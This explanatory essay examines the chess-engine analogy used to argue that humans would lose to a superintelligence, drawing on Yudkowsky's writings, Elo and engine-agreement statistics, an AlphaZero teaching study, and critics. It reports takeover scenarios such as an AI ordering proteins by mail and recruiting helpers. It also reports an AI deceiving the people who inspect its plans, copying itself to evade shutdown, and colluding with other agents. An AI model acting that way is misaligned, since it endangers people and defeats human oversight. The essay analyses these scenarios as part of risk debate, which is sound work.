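# The chess-engine analogy for superintelligent strategy, and its critics

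## What does the chess-engine analogy claim, and who has used it?

The chess-engine analogy is an argument in the debate over whether advanced AI could end in disaster for humanity. It compares people in conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, to an ordinary player facing a strong chess program. The player cannot predict the program's moves but can still be almost certain of losing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument most of its present wording, though parts of it are older.

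People use the chess-engine analogy to argue that being unable to say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is no evidence of safety. A beginner who is about to lose to a chess program cannot name the move that will beat him either, and his failure to name it does not protect him. The analogy typically comes up after someone warns that a superintelligence with goals opposed to human ones would defeat humanity, and a sceptic asks how, given that an AI is software running on machines that people own and can unplug. If the first speaker offers a scenario, the sceptic looks for the weak step, finds one, and is reassured. The first speaker can instead use the analogy to justify not offering a scenario, which would otherwise look evasive.

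### The chess behind it

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The best engines have long been far stronger than any human. The usual example in this debate is Stockfish, which is free to download.

Chess has fixed rules and both sides see the whole board, so in principle a player could work everything out in advance by drawing a game tree. The present position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each legal reply branches off that move, and so on to the end of every possible game. The tree grows too fast for any human or computer to search all of it. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 positions after one move each. In the middle of a game, about 30 legal moves per position is common, and at that rate looking five moves ahead for each side means 30^10 lines of play, or roughly 590 trillion. An engine searches part of the tree,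 gives each position where the search stops a score that estimates how good it is, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can get against good replies.

Sacrifices matter especially for the analogy, because a player gives up a piece on purpose for a later advantage, perhaps a checkmate eight moves on. An opponent who can see only three moves ahead sees a free piece. Something similar happened in Go, when professionals watching DeepMind's program AlphaGo thought it was making mistakes. The moral, according to a text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, is that when you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y.

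Chess players also have an unusually good way of putting a number on strength. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the rating system that most federations use, and in it only the difference between two ratings matters. If D is the opponent's rating minus one's own, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equal players D is 0, and each expects 1/(1 + 1), or half the points. For a player 400 points weaker than the opponent, the power of ten is 10^1 and the expected score is 1/11, about 9%. Now take a player whose rating is 800 points below the engine's. The power of ten is 10^(800/400) = 10^2 = 100, so the expected score is 1/101, just under 1%. Over a hundred games that comes to about one point, which could be one win or two draws, with losses in all the rest.

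The rating formula forecasts the result of a game from two numbers that summarise past results, without using any information about the moves. Anyone who trusts a rating list is therefore already making the ordinary kind of prediction the analogy describes.

A single rating doesn't fully describe a chess player's skill, a complication Yudkowsky addresses in his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. A small-town player called Mr. Humman, sure that he has reached the top tier of chess, plays an opponent who has yet to lose a game in the town. In a passage reproduced in apriiori's blog post *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), another character, Tessa, tells him that there are many small differences in skill behind a big difference in rating. These differences vary across the positions that tend to come up, and most but not all of them favor the stronger player.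 She has little patience with people who stop at that observation. It could matter between players 50 points apart, since a lucky choice of opening might decide the game, but it hardly matters at 800 points.

### From an unwritable story to Stockfish 17

The oldest part of the argument comes from science fiction. In 1966 the American writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee made as intelligent as a human by surgery and a wireless link to a database. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, opens with his explanation. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took this to be a general problem for writers who imagine minds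 greater than their own. He also expected the problem to arise outside fiction. When such minds exist, he wrote, history reaches a kind of singularity, where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding".

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a similar worry before Vinge, remarking in 1960 that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that baffled their programmers. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety, uses the remark as one of its epigraphs.

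Neither Wiener's remark nor Vinge's story includes a prediction of who wins. If the world really passed beyond human understanding, it might be most sensible to make no forecast, and a sceptic could say that the person predicting doom knows as little as everyone else. Yudkowsky supplied the missing prediction in two blog posts of October 2008. The first, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), is about playing a superior opponent. He writes that he cannot predict where the opponent will move but can predict that he will lose, and that the more a move surprises him, the more confident he becomes of losing.

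The second post, Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), describes a hypothetical game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find himself, so he would give the same guess for both. He argues that believing Kasparov is better means expecting the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. That class of positions is very large and vague, but the belief is testable because many other final positions would refute it.

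He then moves from chess to an example without an opponent. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident that it will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took entirely different turns. According to the post, he can be confident only if he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city. A skilled driver who didn't know the city either might well fail to get him there in time, which matters for how far the analogy applies.

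Yudkowsky and others later named these ideas. The Arbital entry *Vinge's Principle* holds that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent one's exact moves. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of the moves but more sure of the result. The entry on Vingean uncertainty explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, so it departs from Vinge's conclusion.

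In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. Item 28 in the copy that MIRI hosts comes closest to the chess argument. He writes, "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't", and concludes that people cannot foresee all its options. The option space corresponds to the game tree in chess. In the next item, he adds that the AI's outputs pass through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly know, before they have their consequences. In item 30, he argues that any plan powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI would depend on facts that the AI had worked out and its operators had not, so the operators could not check the plan using their own knowledge.

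None of these three items mentions chess, and they directly address a different hope from the sceptic's, which is that a powerful AI could propose plans and humans could inspect them before acting. But the reasoning is the same, because someone who could reliably spot the trap in every plan could also have foreseen it.

The list also gives sceptics a scenario. In item 2, the AI gets internet access, emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix the results in a beaker, as the first step towards self-replicating microscopic machines. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound: a smarter mind would do at least this well, probably by some route he hasn't thought of. He recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and says he hears this less since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. This is a fair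 point against those critics, but it shows only that one step was easier than they supposed, not that later and harder steps, such as designing working machines out of proteins, are easier too.

Item 36 goes further than the chess analogy. A thirteenth-century engineer could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air came out, because the design depends on laws of physics he doesn't know. A beaten chess player, by contrast, knows all the rules and can usually replay the game with an engine until he sees where it went wrong. Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. But he thinks that in a complicated domain they understand poorly, such as the human mind, people should expect to lose to strategies they would not understand even after watching them work.

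The chess comparison reached its widest audience in an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME on 29 March 2023, responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He wrote that the likely result of facing an opposed superhuman intelligence is "a total loss", and offered three metaphors: "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", the 11th century fighting the 21st, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. The first two differ in what each side starts with. The child and Stockfish have the same sixteen pieces each, so only skill separates them. The 21st century would also have tanks and aircraft, which took many people centuries of work to develop. An AI that starts out on somebody else's computers has no tanks, and the sceptic wanted to know how it would get from there to the position of the 21st century. Yudkowsky briefly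 gives the same answer, that it could order proteins from laboratories by mail.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The plainest statement of the analogy in any of these texts is on the book's website, in the answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* According to the answer, people playing Stockfish 17 could not predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but could easily predict the winner. The answer then extends this to AIs that steer the real world with the words "So too". The smarter such AIs are, it claims, the harder it is to predict what they will do and the easier it is to predict that they will reach their goals. The argument is hard to fault as a claim about chess, but the answer gives no separate reason for applying it to the real world.

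*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a different lesson from chess programs. It treats them as a preview of superintelligence but concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". For example, it argues that the physics of energy production is so well understood and so constrained that any power source a superintelligence built would probably be one that humans had at least considered. If that is right, a superintelligence's options in some important parts of the real world are less surprising than a chess engine's.

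### Three claims in one

The analogy is quick to state because it packs three claims into a single picture:

1. The weaker side cannot foresee the stronger side's moves.
2. The weaker side can foresee the outcome.
3. The world is enough like a game for both of these to hold there as well.

The analogy can support a modest conclusion or an ambitious one, and the two need different premises. The modest conclusion, from the opening exchange, is that failing to name the AI's winning move is no evidence of safety. This follows as long as people could not foresee the moves in the real world. They would probably be unable to name a winning move if a superintelligence would win, and they would also be unable to name one if it would not, so their failure to name one cannot help anyone tell the two cases apart. The reasoning fails in tic-tac-toe because a player can check every line, and if he finds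 no winning move for his opponent, there isn't one.

The ambitious conclusion, the "total loss" in the TIME article, depends on all three claims. Someone could agree that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would try and still think that many of its attempts would fail.

Two further assumptions are not part of the analogy. The first is that the AI's goals conflict with human survival. An engine tries to beat its opponent because its programmers built it to win, but the case for expecting an AI to be hostile rests on separate arguments about how its goals form and how useful power is for almost any goal. The second is that the AI acts in the wider world at all. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Superhuman skill in one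 domain is no reason to predict victory in a larger one, and the analogy is about an AI whose skill already covers the larger domain.

Most of the dispute is over the third claim, part of which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman addressed in a 2022 essay against "3-dimensional chess" takeovers. The later questions test all three claims. The first is how anyone can be justified in predicting a result without predicting the moves. The next is whether that prediction still holds when the game has hidden information, unequal forces and a future that may be too chaotic for any player to calculate.

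## How can anyone know who will win without knowing the moves?

It can seem contradictory to be sure how a chess game will end while having little idea how it will get there. The moves alone determine the final position, so someone who cannot predict them seems to have no basis for predicting the result. The usual example in this part of the debate is Deep Blue, an IBM program that played two six-game matches against Kasparov. According to Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Deep Blue lost the 1996 match with 2 points and won the 1997 match with 3½.

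### Why nobody can predict a stronger player move by move

Vinge's principle, that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, rests on a short proof by contradiction. Arbital gives it for Deep Blue, and step by step it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a club player could name Deep Blue's move in any position before Deep Blue made it.
2. He could then sit down against anyone, ask himself at each turn what Deep Blue would play in his place, and play that.
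3. His games would be the games Deep Blue would have played, so he would score as well as Deep Blue.
4. But he is a club player and scores much worse. So he cannot name Deep Blue's move in every position.

The people who wrote the program couldn't predict its moves either, because they had designed it to play better than they did. They still knew how it chose its moves and that it would try to win.

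A reader's comment under the Arbital entry objects that Deep Blue is a program, so a person could work out its exact move by following its instructions on paper. This is true, and the entry allows for it by restricting the principle to prediction without machine aid. That person would be running Deep Blue by hand, and at a minute per position, a search of only a million positions would take nearly two years of nonstop work. The reader also doubts that a program that simply examines positions faster is more intelligent than a human, but the proof relies only on Deep Blue playing better than the person under a time limit.

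The proof that a stronger opponent must be unpredictable doesn't show that an unpredictable opponent must be stronger, so being unable to foresee the moves is no reason to expect defeat. Kasparov surely couldn't have named all of Deep Blue's moves in advance in 1996, but he won the match 4–2. A player who chose legal moves by rolling dice would be harder to predict than Deep Blue and would lose to almost anyone.

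That expectation needs other evidence, about what the opponent is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. For a chess engine, people know that its programmers built it to win, and they have its past results. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, lists Stockfish 16 at 3544 and Magnus Carlsen as the only human above 2800. By the Elo formula, someone rated 2800 should score a little over one point in a hundred games against it. The exact figure is unreliable because, as Regan also notes, games between computers do not connect to the human rating scale. But the gap is so wide that even a large error in it would hardly change the forecast. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence, so any confidence about one has to rest on other evidence.

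### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to separate predicting the moves from predicting the result. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a player writes down a probability for every legal move. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which it will play, he can give each one 5%, and his probabilities will be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events he rates at 5% happen 5% of the time.

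He then plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities he would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. If he gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue has a 30% chance of playing it. In any given position, he therefore makes the same predictions about both opponents' next moves. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and, if he is a good player, to beat RandomBlue. If he had assigned 5% to each of 20 moves, for example, RandomBlue would soon give away pieces.

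The difference shows up most clearly after a surprise. Suppose that one legal move gives up the queen for a pawn. The player thinks there is a 1% chance that this starts a winning combination too deep for him to see, and a 99% chance that it is simply a blunder. He believes that Deep Blue would play the move 95% of the time if the combination were real, and one time in a thousand, by mistake, if it were not. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) His probability that Deep Blue gives up its queen is then

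0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01049

or about 1%, and RandomBlue gives up its queen equally often. Say that Deep Blue does it. The probability that the combination is real rises to 0.0095/0.01049, about 91%, and the player should expect to lose sooner than he thought. If RandomBlue does it, the probability stays at 1%, because the random draw has no connection with whether the combination is there. He should take the queen and expect an easy win.

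Arbital makes the same point in terms of expected value. Deep Blue plays the legal move that it estimates gives the best chance of winning. If it plays a move its opponent thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above all the ones he thought better. He may have overrated one of those, but probably not all of them, so he should mostly conclude that the surprising move is stronger than he had realised.

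How much he should change his estimate depends on how strong he thinks the opponent is. Suppose a fellow club player gives up the queen, and this player would see a real combination half the time and blunder the queen one time in fifty. The probability that the combination is real then rises only to 0.005/0.0248, or about 20%, so a blunder is still the more likely explanation. Yudkowsky's remark that surprising moves made him more confident of losing therefore applies only to opponents who rarely make mistakes. A surprising move can add to other evidence that an opponent is strong, but it isn't enough on its own.

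### Knowing the rules without knowing what follows from them

It may still seem that one of the player's two forecasts must be wrong. If he has a probability for every move, he should be able to calculate the probability that he loses. He would multiply the probabilities of the moves in each possible game, then add up the results for the games he loses. RandomBlue's moves have the same probabilities, so the total would have to be the same for both opponents.

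A logically omniscient player, one who knew every consequence of what he already knew, could do that sum, and his two forecasts would agree. But no real player can do it, because the game tree is far too large. A real player estimates move probabilities for one position at a time, as it arises, and bases his forecast of the result on the opponent's record. Nothing he can calculate forces the two forecasts to match.

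Arithmetic gives a simpler case. Someone asked for the fourth digit of the product of two seven-digit numbers, with no time to work it out, might reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. She knows the rules of multiplication, which determine the answer, but not the answer itself. She would also give each digit a 10% chance of appearing on a calculator or a ten-sided die. But she would bet heavily that the calculator's digit was right and put the odds at nine to one against the die's, so she would learn something about the product only from the calculator.

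A footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website explains chess in much the same way. The rules determine a vast structure of possible games, but no player, including Stockfish, can see all of it. A stronger player knows more about that structure. When a stronger player's move surprises a weaker one, the weaker player learns a new fact about the consequences of rules he already knew, and that fact bears on who will win.

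Players can be ignorant of these consequences even with very few pieces on the board. Regan explains that every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move if both sides play perfectly, whether or not anyone knows which. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, players had long believed that the defending rook must stay close to its king. Computers showed that the rook could often leave, harass the attacker from the side and hold out for up to 31 moves. Ken Thompson, who had worked out the whole ending for his program Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 to win it within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed, but he studied the ending at length, tried again and captured the rook on move 50. Tables of perfect play now cover every position with up to seven pieces. They take up 140 terabytes, though the rules that generate them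 are short enough to fit on a postcard. In one of these positions, it takes 545 moves to force checkmate.

Engines have this limitation too. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, by Regan and Haworth, uses programs that play far better than humans as a "relatively omniscient" guide to the quality of human moves, but an engine's evaluation can change as it searches deeper. Regan's *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) traces how Stockfish 7 compared a queen move and a rook move in one position. At depth 12 it scored the queen move about a third of a pawn worse, and at depth 21 it scored the two as equal. Arbital uses the term Vingean reflection for the general problem of how a reasoner can judge its own future thinking, or a successor's, without knowing the conclusions in advance.

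All of this depends on the game being too big to work out completely. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who has learned the perfect replies knows everything a superintelligence could know about the game, and could be surprised only by which of several equally good moves it chose. Arbital warns that the expectation of unpredictable moves may fail when a domain is very simple and sufficiently closed, meaning that nothing outside the domain can affect it. Tic-tac-toe isn't closed if a player can bribe the referee, because the perfect replies don't cover bribes.

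### How often people find the engine's move

Vinge's principle rules out only perfect prediction. A club player could predict nine in ten of a strong engine's moves without contradicting it, and people who watch strong engines do anticipate many of their moves. For example, even a beginner can predict the next move when only one recapture makes sense.

Regan has data on how often honest humans choose the move that an engine ranks first. He needs it for his statistical models of chess players, which he builds partly to detect cheating. The data measure agreement, not forecasting, because nobody asked the players what an engine would do. But a player's best guess at a stronger opponent's move is usually the move he would choose himself, so the two rates should be close.

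*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* reports on 497 tournament games between strong amateurs rated from 2040 to 2060. Leaving out the first eight turns of each game left 26,450 positions. The players chose the engine's top-ranked move in 12,388 of them, or about 47%. They chose its second-ranked move in 18% and its third in 9%. In about 6% of positions, they played a move that the engine ranked below tenth.

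The average hides large differences between positions. In one position from the data, White can recapture a pawn in three ways. White took with a pawn, the engine's choice, in 151 of the 155 recorded games that reached that position. Two turns later in the same game, Black faces a less obvious decision. Players chose the engine's move in 683 of the 911 recorded games that reached this second position, or 75%, and many of these players were probably following earlier games. *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, a University at Buffalo page on detecting cheats, explains that strong players are much more likely to find a move when the engine rates it clearly above the others.

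This mattered during the 2006 world championship match, when Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because his moves in the second game matched the program Rybka more than 80% of the time. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the moves were practically forced. Without them, Kramnik's rate of agreement was normal.

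Even a good rate of agreement falls apart over a whole game. Take a stronger player who matches the engine on 55% of his moves. The figure is illustrative and does not come from Regan's data. If the chance is the same on every move and each move is independent of the others, the chance of matching 40 moves in a row is

0.55^40 ≈ 4 × 10^−11

or about one in 24 billion. At the amateurs' 47%, it is about 7 in 10^14. Real chances vary from move to move, and for a given average this makes a perfect run less likely still. If 20 of the moves were nearly forced, with a 95% chance each, and the other 20 were hard, with 15%, the average would still be 55%, but the chance of matching all 40 would drop to about one in 10^17. A game full of forced moves is another matter. At 80% a move, a run of 40 would come up about once in 7,500 games.

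These figures are approximate because engines change their preferred move during a search, especially early on (ECU Magazine, 2025). Counting a match whenever the played move tops the engine's list at any point gives too many matches. Regan's screening test therefore runs the engine for a set time and by default counts moves from turn 9 to turn 60.

He has also built something that works much like RandomBlue. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describes the procedure: take a player's rating, work out a probability for each legal move, paint the moves onto a thousand-sided die in proportion, and roll it. The probabilities come from the engine's own scores. In a common version of such models, a move that the engine scores δ below the best move has the probability

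p = p₁ × e^(−βδ)

where p₁ is the probability of the best move and β is larger for stronger players. Regan's own formula is more elaborate. In the position with three recaptures, his older model gave the pawn capture 58%, a knight capture 14% and a bishop capture 10%. A die painted in this way takes with the bishop about one game in ten, though none of the 155 recorded players did. The numbers are sensible as an expression of uncertainty, but anyone who played by them would be making moves that human players at once see to be poor.

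None of this measures how much a failed prediction matters. Often it doesn't matter, because the engine's second choice may be almost as good as its first. But one unforeseen move can also decide the game, so a player might foresee 39 of the engine's 40 moves and lose to the other one. Anticipating most of what a superintelligence would do would therefore not be much comfort. People who could anticipate none of it wouldn't necessarily lose, either, since that would depend on how much the surprises achieved.

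### Predicting a plan, following it and explaining it afterwards

A sceptic who asks how an AI would win wants a prediction. An engineer who checks an AI's plan before anyone acts on it has to judge whether and why it would work. A player who goes over a lost game is trying to explain what happened. Someone can fail at one of these tasks and succeed at another, but people arguing about superintelligence often switch between them without saying so.

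A person may know roughly what kinds of steps a better planner will take and still be unable to write down the plan. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. Without knowing what it was for, they could guess that its pipes were made of metal to keep their shape and that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently. Similarly, someone watching Stockfish can expect it to keep its king safe and capture undefended pieces, but can't say on which move.

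Checking a plan is often much easier than finding it. A club player who misses a checkmate in three can usually confirm it within minutes once shown it, by trying each defence. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which concerns moves that nobody has revealed yet. In item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that if humans can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions before it takes them, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. This is too strong as a general rule, because a program that finds the checkmate may be far better at chess than the person who confirms it.

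The claim that people couldn't check a superintelligence's plan becomes more plausible as plans get longer. A winning plan in chess must answer every defence, so the work of checking it multiplies with each move. Nobody could verify a 545-move win by hand. Yudkowsky also has in mind plans that unfold in the real world, where the checker has no complete list of possible replies. In item 31 he adds that an AI, unlike a chess engine, might choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

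The thirteenth-century engineer with Yudkowsky's air conditioner fails at all three tasks. He could not have predicted the machine, and the drawings don't help him, because the design relies on a fluid absorbing heat as it evaporates and releasing it as it condenses under pressure. If he saw the machine run, he could feel the cold air and would have to accept that it worked, but he still couldn't explain it.

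Chess offers a way to test how large these gaps are between the best humans and a stronger program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess solely by playing against itself.

They started from the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes inside itself for each position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rated lower, and looked for a pattern in the numbers that was stronger along the chosen line. In symbols, they looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

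v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ holds the network's numbers for the chosen line and z⁻ those for the inferior one. They treated each such vector as a candidate concept, which they define as a unit of knowledge. (For plans whose point is to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about the best move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The search for a suitable earlier version alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates and left fewer than 2% of the original set.

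In the test with humans, each grandmaster first solved puzzles whose correct answer was AlphaZero's move, then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts at any stage. All four participants had held world championship titles, according to the paper. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), lists one participant's rating as between 2600 and 2700 and the other three as between 2700 and 2800.

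| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The first phase is in effect a test of prediction, and some of the best players in the world got three-quarters of the positions wrong. That isn't a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose hard positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

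In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour works because the pawn's advance weakens the black king, which allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained what was wrong with his own move. On puzzles built around this concept, he went from solving none out of four to two out of four. He couldn't predict the plan, but he could follow it when he saw it and could sometimes find similar plans afterwards.

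The result is tentative. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts tested, the same on three and worse on two. Only four of them took part, and there was no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from a general readiness to look for strange moves after seeing a dozen of them. The scoring was also crude. The earlier version of the paper describes a grandmaster who chose AlphaZero's move but missed a further point behind it, and reports that players in the last phase often mentioned the right move and then rejected it. A larger limitation is that the researchers filtered out nearly all the candidate concepts, many of them because they were hard to teach or already familiar. They can therefore say that some of what AlphaZero knows is within human reach, but not how much.

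Chess may also be an unusually favourable case. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts, though AlphaZero had learned without any human examples. At least in chess, this counts against a sweeping version of item 33 in *AGI Ruin*, which holds that an AI's thoughts are not built from the same concepts as human ones. But AlphaZero and human players had learned the same game from the same complete set of rules, so a few worked examples could show the grandmasters consequences they had missed, whereas the thirteenth-century engineer would first need to learn some physics.

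## How is the world unlike a chessboard?

In 2018, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing". Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes the remark to argue that a program that masters chess is not about to take over everything else. Chess players see every piece at all times, while doctors and business negotiators have to act on partial information. How far better thinking can make up for missing information is a large question. Chess is also unusual in several other ways, and they don't all support the same side of the argument.

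### Rules, players and endings

Chess has fixed rules that both players know. The laws of physics are fixed too, but nobody knows everything they allow, so someone who knows more can make moves that others don't know exist. An opponent can also break rules that people make, such as laws and computer permissions. This favours the machine if it is better at finding such moves. But humans can also do things that chess forbids. A losing player can't win by switching Stockfish off, whereas a company that dislikes what its AI is doing can shut down the computers, provided it notices in time and the AI isn't running anywhere else.

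Equal starting forces are the feature of chess whose absence most clearly helps humans, who begin with the power stations, the armies and the computers that the AI runs on. (How large an advantage of this kind better play can overcome is a separate question, on which chess has some data.)

Chess players take turns, so a faster player can think more deeply about each move but can't make extra ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in minutes, according to the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). The world has no turns, so a faster machine could also act more often. This gives it an advantage in anything done on a computer, but helps it less when the next step has to wait for a delivery or a chemical reaction.

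A chess game has only two players, so nobody can help the weaker one. In a contest with three or more, the weaker players can combine against the strongest, or the strongest can set them against each other, so extra players can help either side. Kraus points out that an AI would face billions of humans and perhaps billions of other highly competent AI agents, many of which might help to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on the human side, and that the agents might collude. Kraus answers that the steering might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

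In chess, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The world also differs from chess in this respect. An AI that wasn't sure of beating humanity might prefer a deal, and so might the humans, so outcomes between total victory and total defeat are possible. That weakens the case for a "total loss". But people, unlike chess pieces, sometimes change sides for money, and an AI with something to offer could recruit helpers from among its opponents. I would therefore not count the possibility of deals in favor of either side of the debate.

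The last difference is that chess has a defined end. After checkmate the loser can set up the pieces and try again, but humanity couldn't do that after extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a line at the point where AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and say that methods for making it safe must work on the first try after that. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) doubt that the line is sharp. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them. If they are right, the lack of a defined end favours humans, who get many rounds against gradually stronger opponents. If the line is sharp, the lack of a defined end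 favours a hostile AI, because it has to succeed only once.

### A forecast without a rating list

Nobody can test a forecast of a contest between a superintelligence and a civilisation the way they can test a forecast based on chess ratings, by arranging more games and counting the points.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* develops this complaint about P(doom), the probability that AI wipes out humanity. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36% of children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his sums, and the next year's records would have exposed a bad mistake. Estimates of P(doom) range from the investor Marc Andreessen's 0 to Yudkowsky's 95–100%, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and no comparable records exist to show which estimate is closest.

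Asking people with a good record on other questions doesn't help much. Superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate at predicting events, earn that reputation on hundreds of questions whose answers are soon known. If the things they rate at 17% happen about 17% of the time, that is a good reason to trust their 17% on the next ceasefire. The Cosmos essay argues that this record is no reason to trust their figure for an event with no comparable cases.

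Even deciding which cases are comparable is difficult. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Extinction caused by AI could be classed as new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability. The chess analogy implicitly classes the conflict as a contest between a strong player and a weak one at the same game, which the strong player nearly always wins. Someone who classed it as a brilliant outsider's attempt to seize control of a country would presumably start from a much lower probability.

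A reader replying to *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post, objects that people can predict things they have never seen. Scientists who had never observed a giant projectile striking a planet could still use physics and geology to work out what would happen. They might get it wrong, but the answer would be knowable in principle. The reader argues that people likewise already know a great deal about algorithms, economics and geopolitics that bears on AI.

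It seems right that a missing track record doesn't make a forecast worthless. But forecasts of impacts rest on precise physics, which scientists can test on smaller objects. They can calculate the energy of the collision as ½mv², where m is the projectile's mass and v its speed. There is no comparable formula for calculating an AI's chance of defeating a government from its abilities. Elo's formula converts ratings into expected scores, but only for players connected by a chain of games, and no such chain connects a superintelligence to humanity.

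### Could anything show that the forecast is wrong?

Suppose a sceptic shows that firms screen every DNA order, so an AI couldn't get dangerous proteins by mail. Someone who expects humanity to lose can answer that a superintelligence would find another way. If the sceptic rules out that way too, the other person can give the same answer again, and the sceptic may reasonably wonder what would count as evidence against the forecast.

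The Cosmos essay asks what outcome would count against a P(doom) of 30%. If AI goes well, the forecaster said that was more likely, and if it goes badly, the forecaster warned of it. The same problem applies to any single probability between 0 and 1. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky, whose figure is high enough that human survival alongside a hostile superintelligence would count heavily against it.

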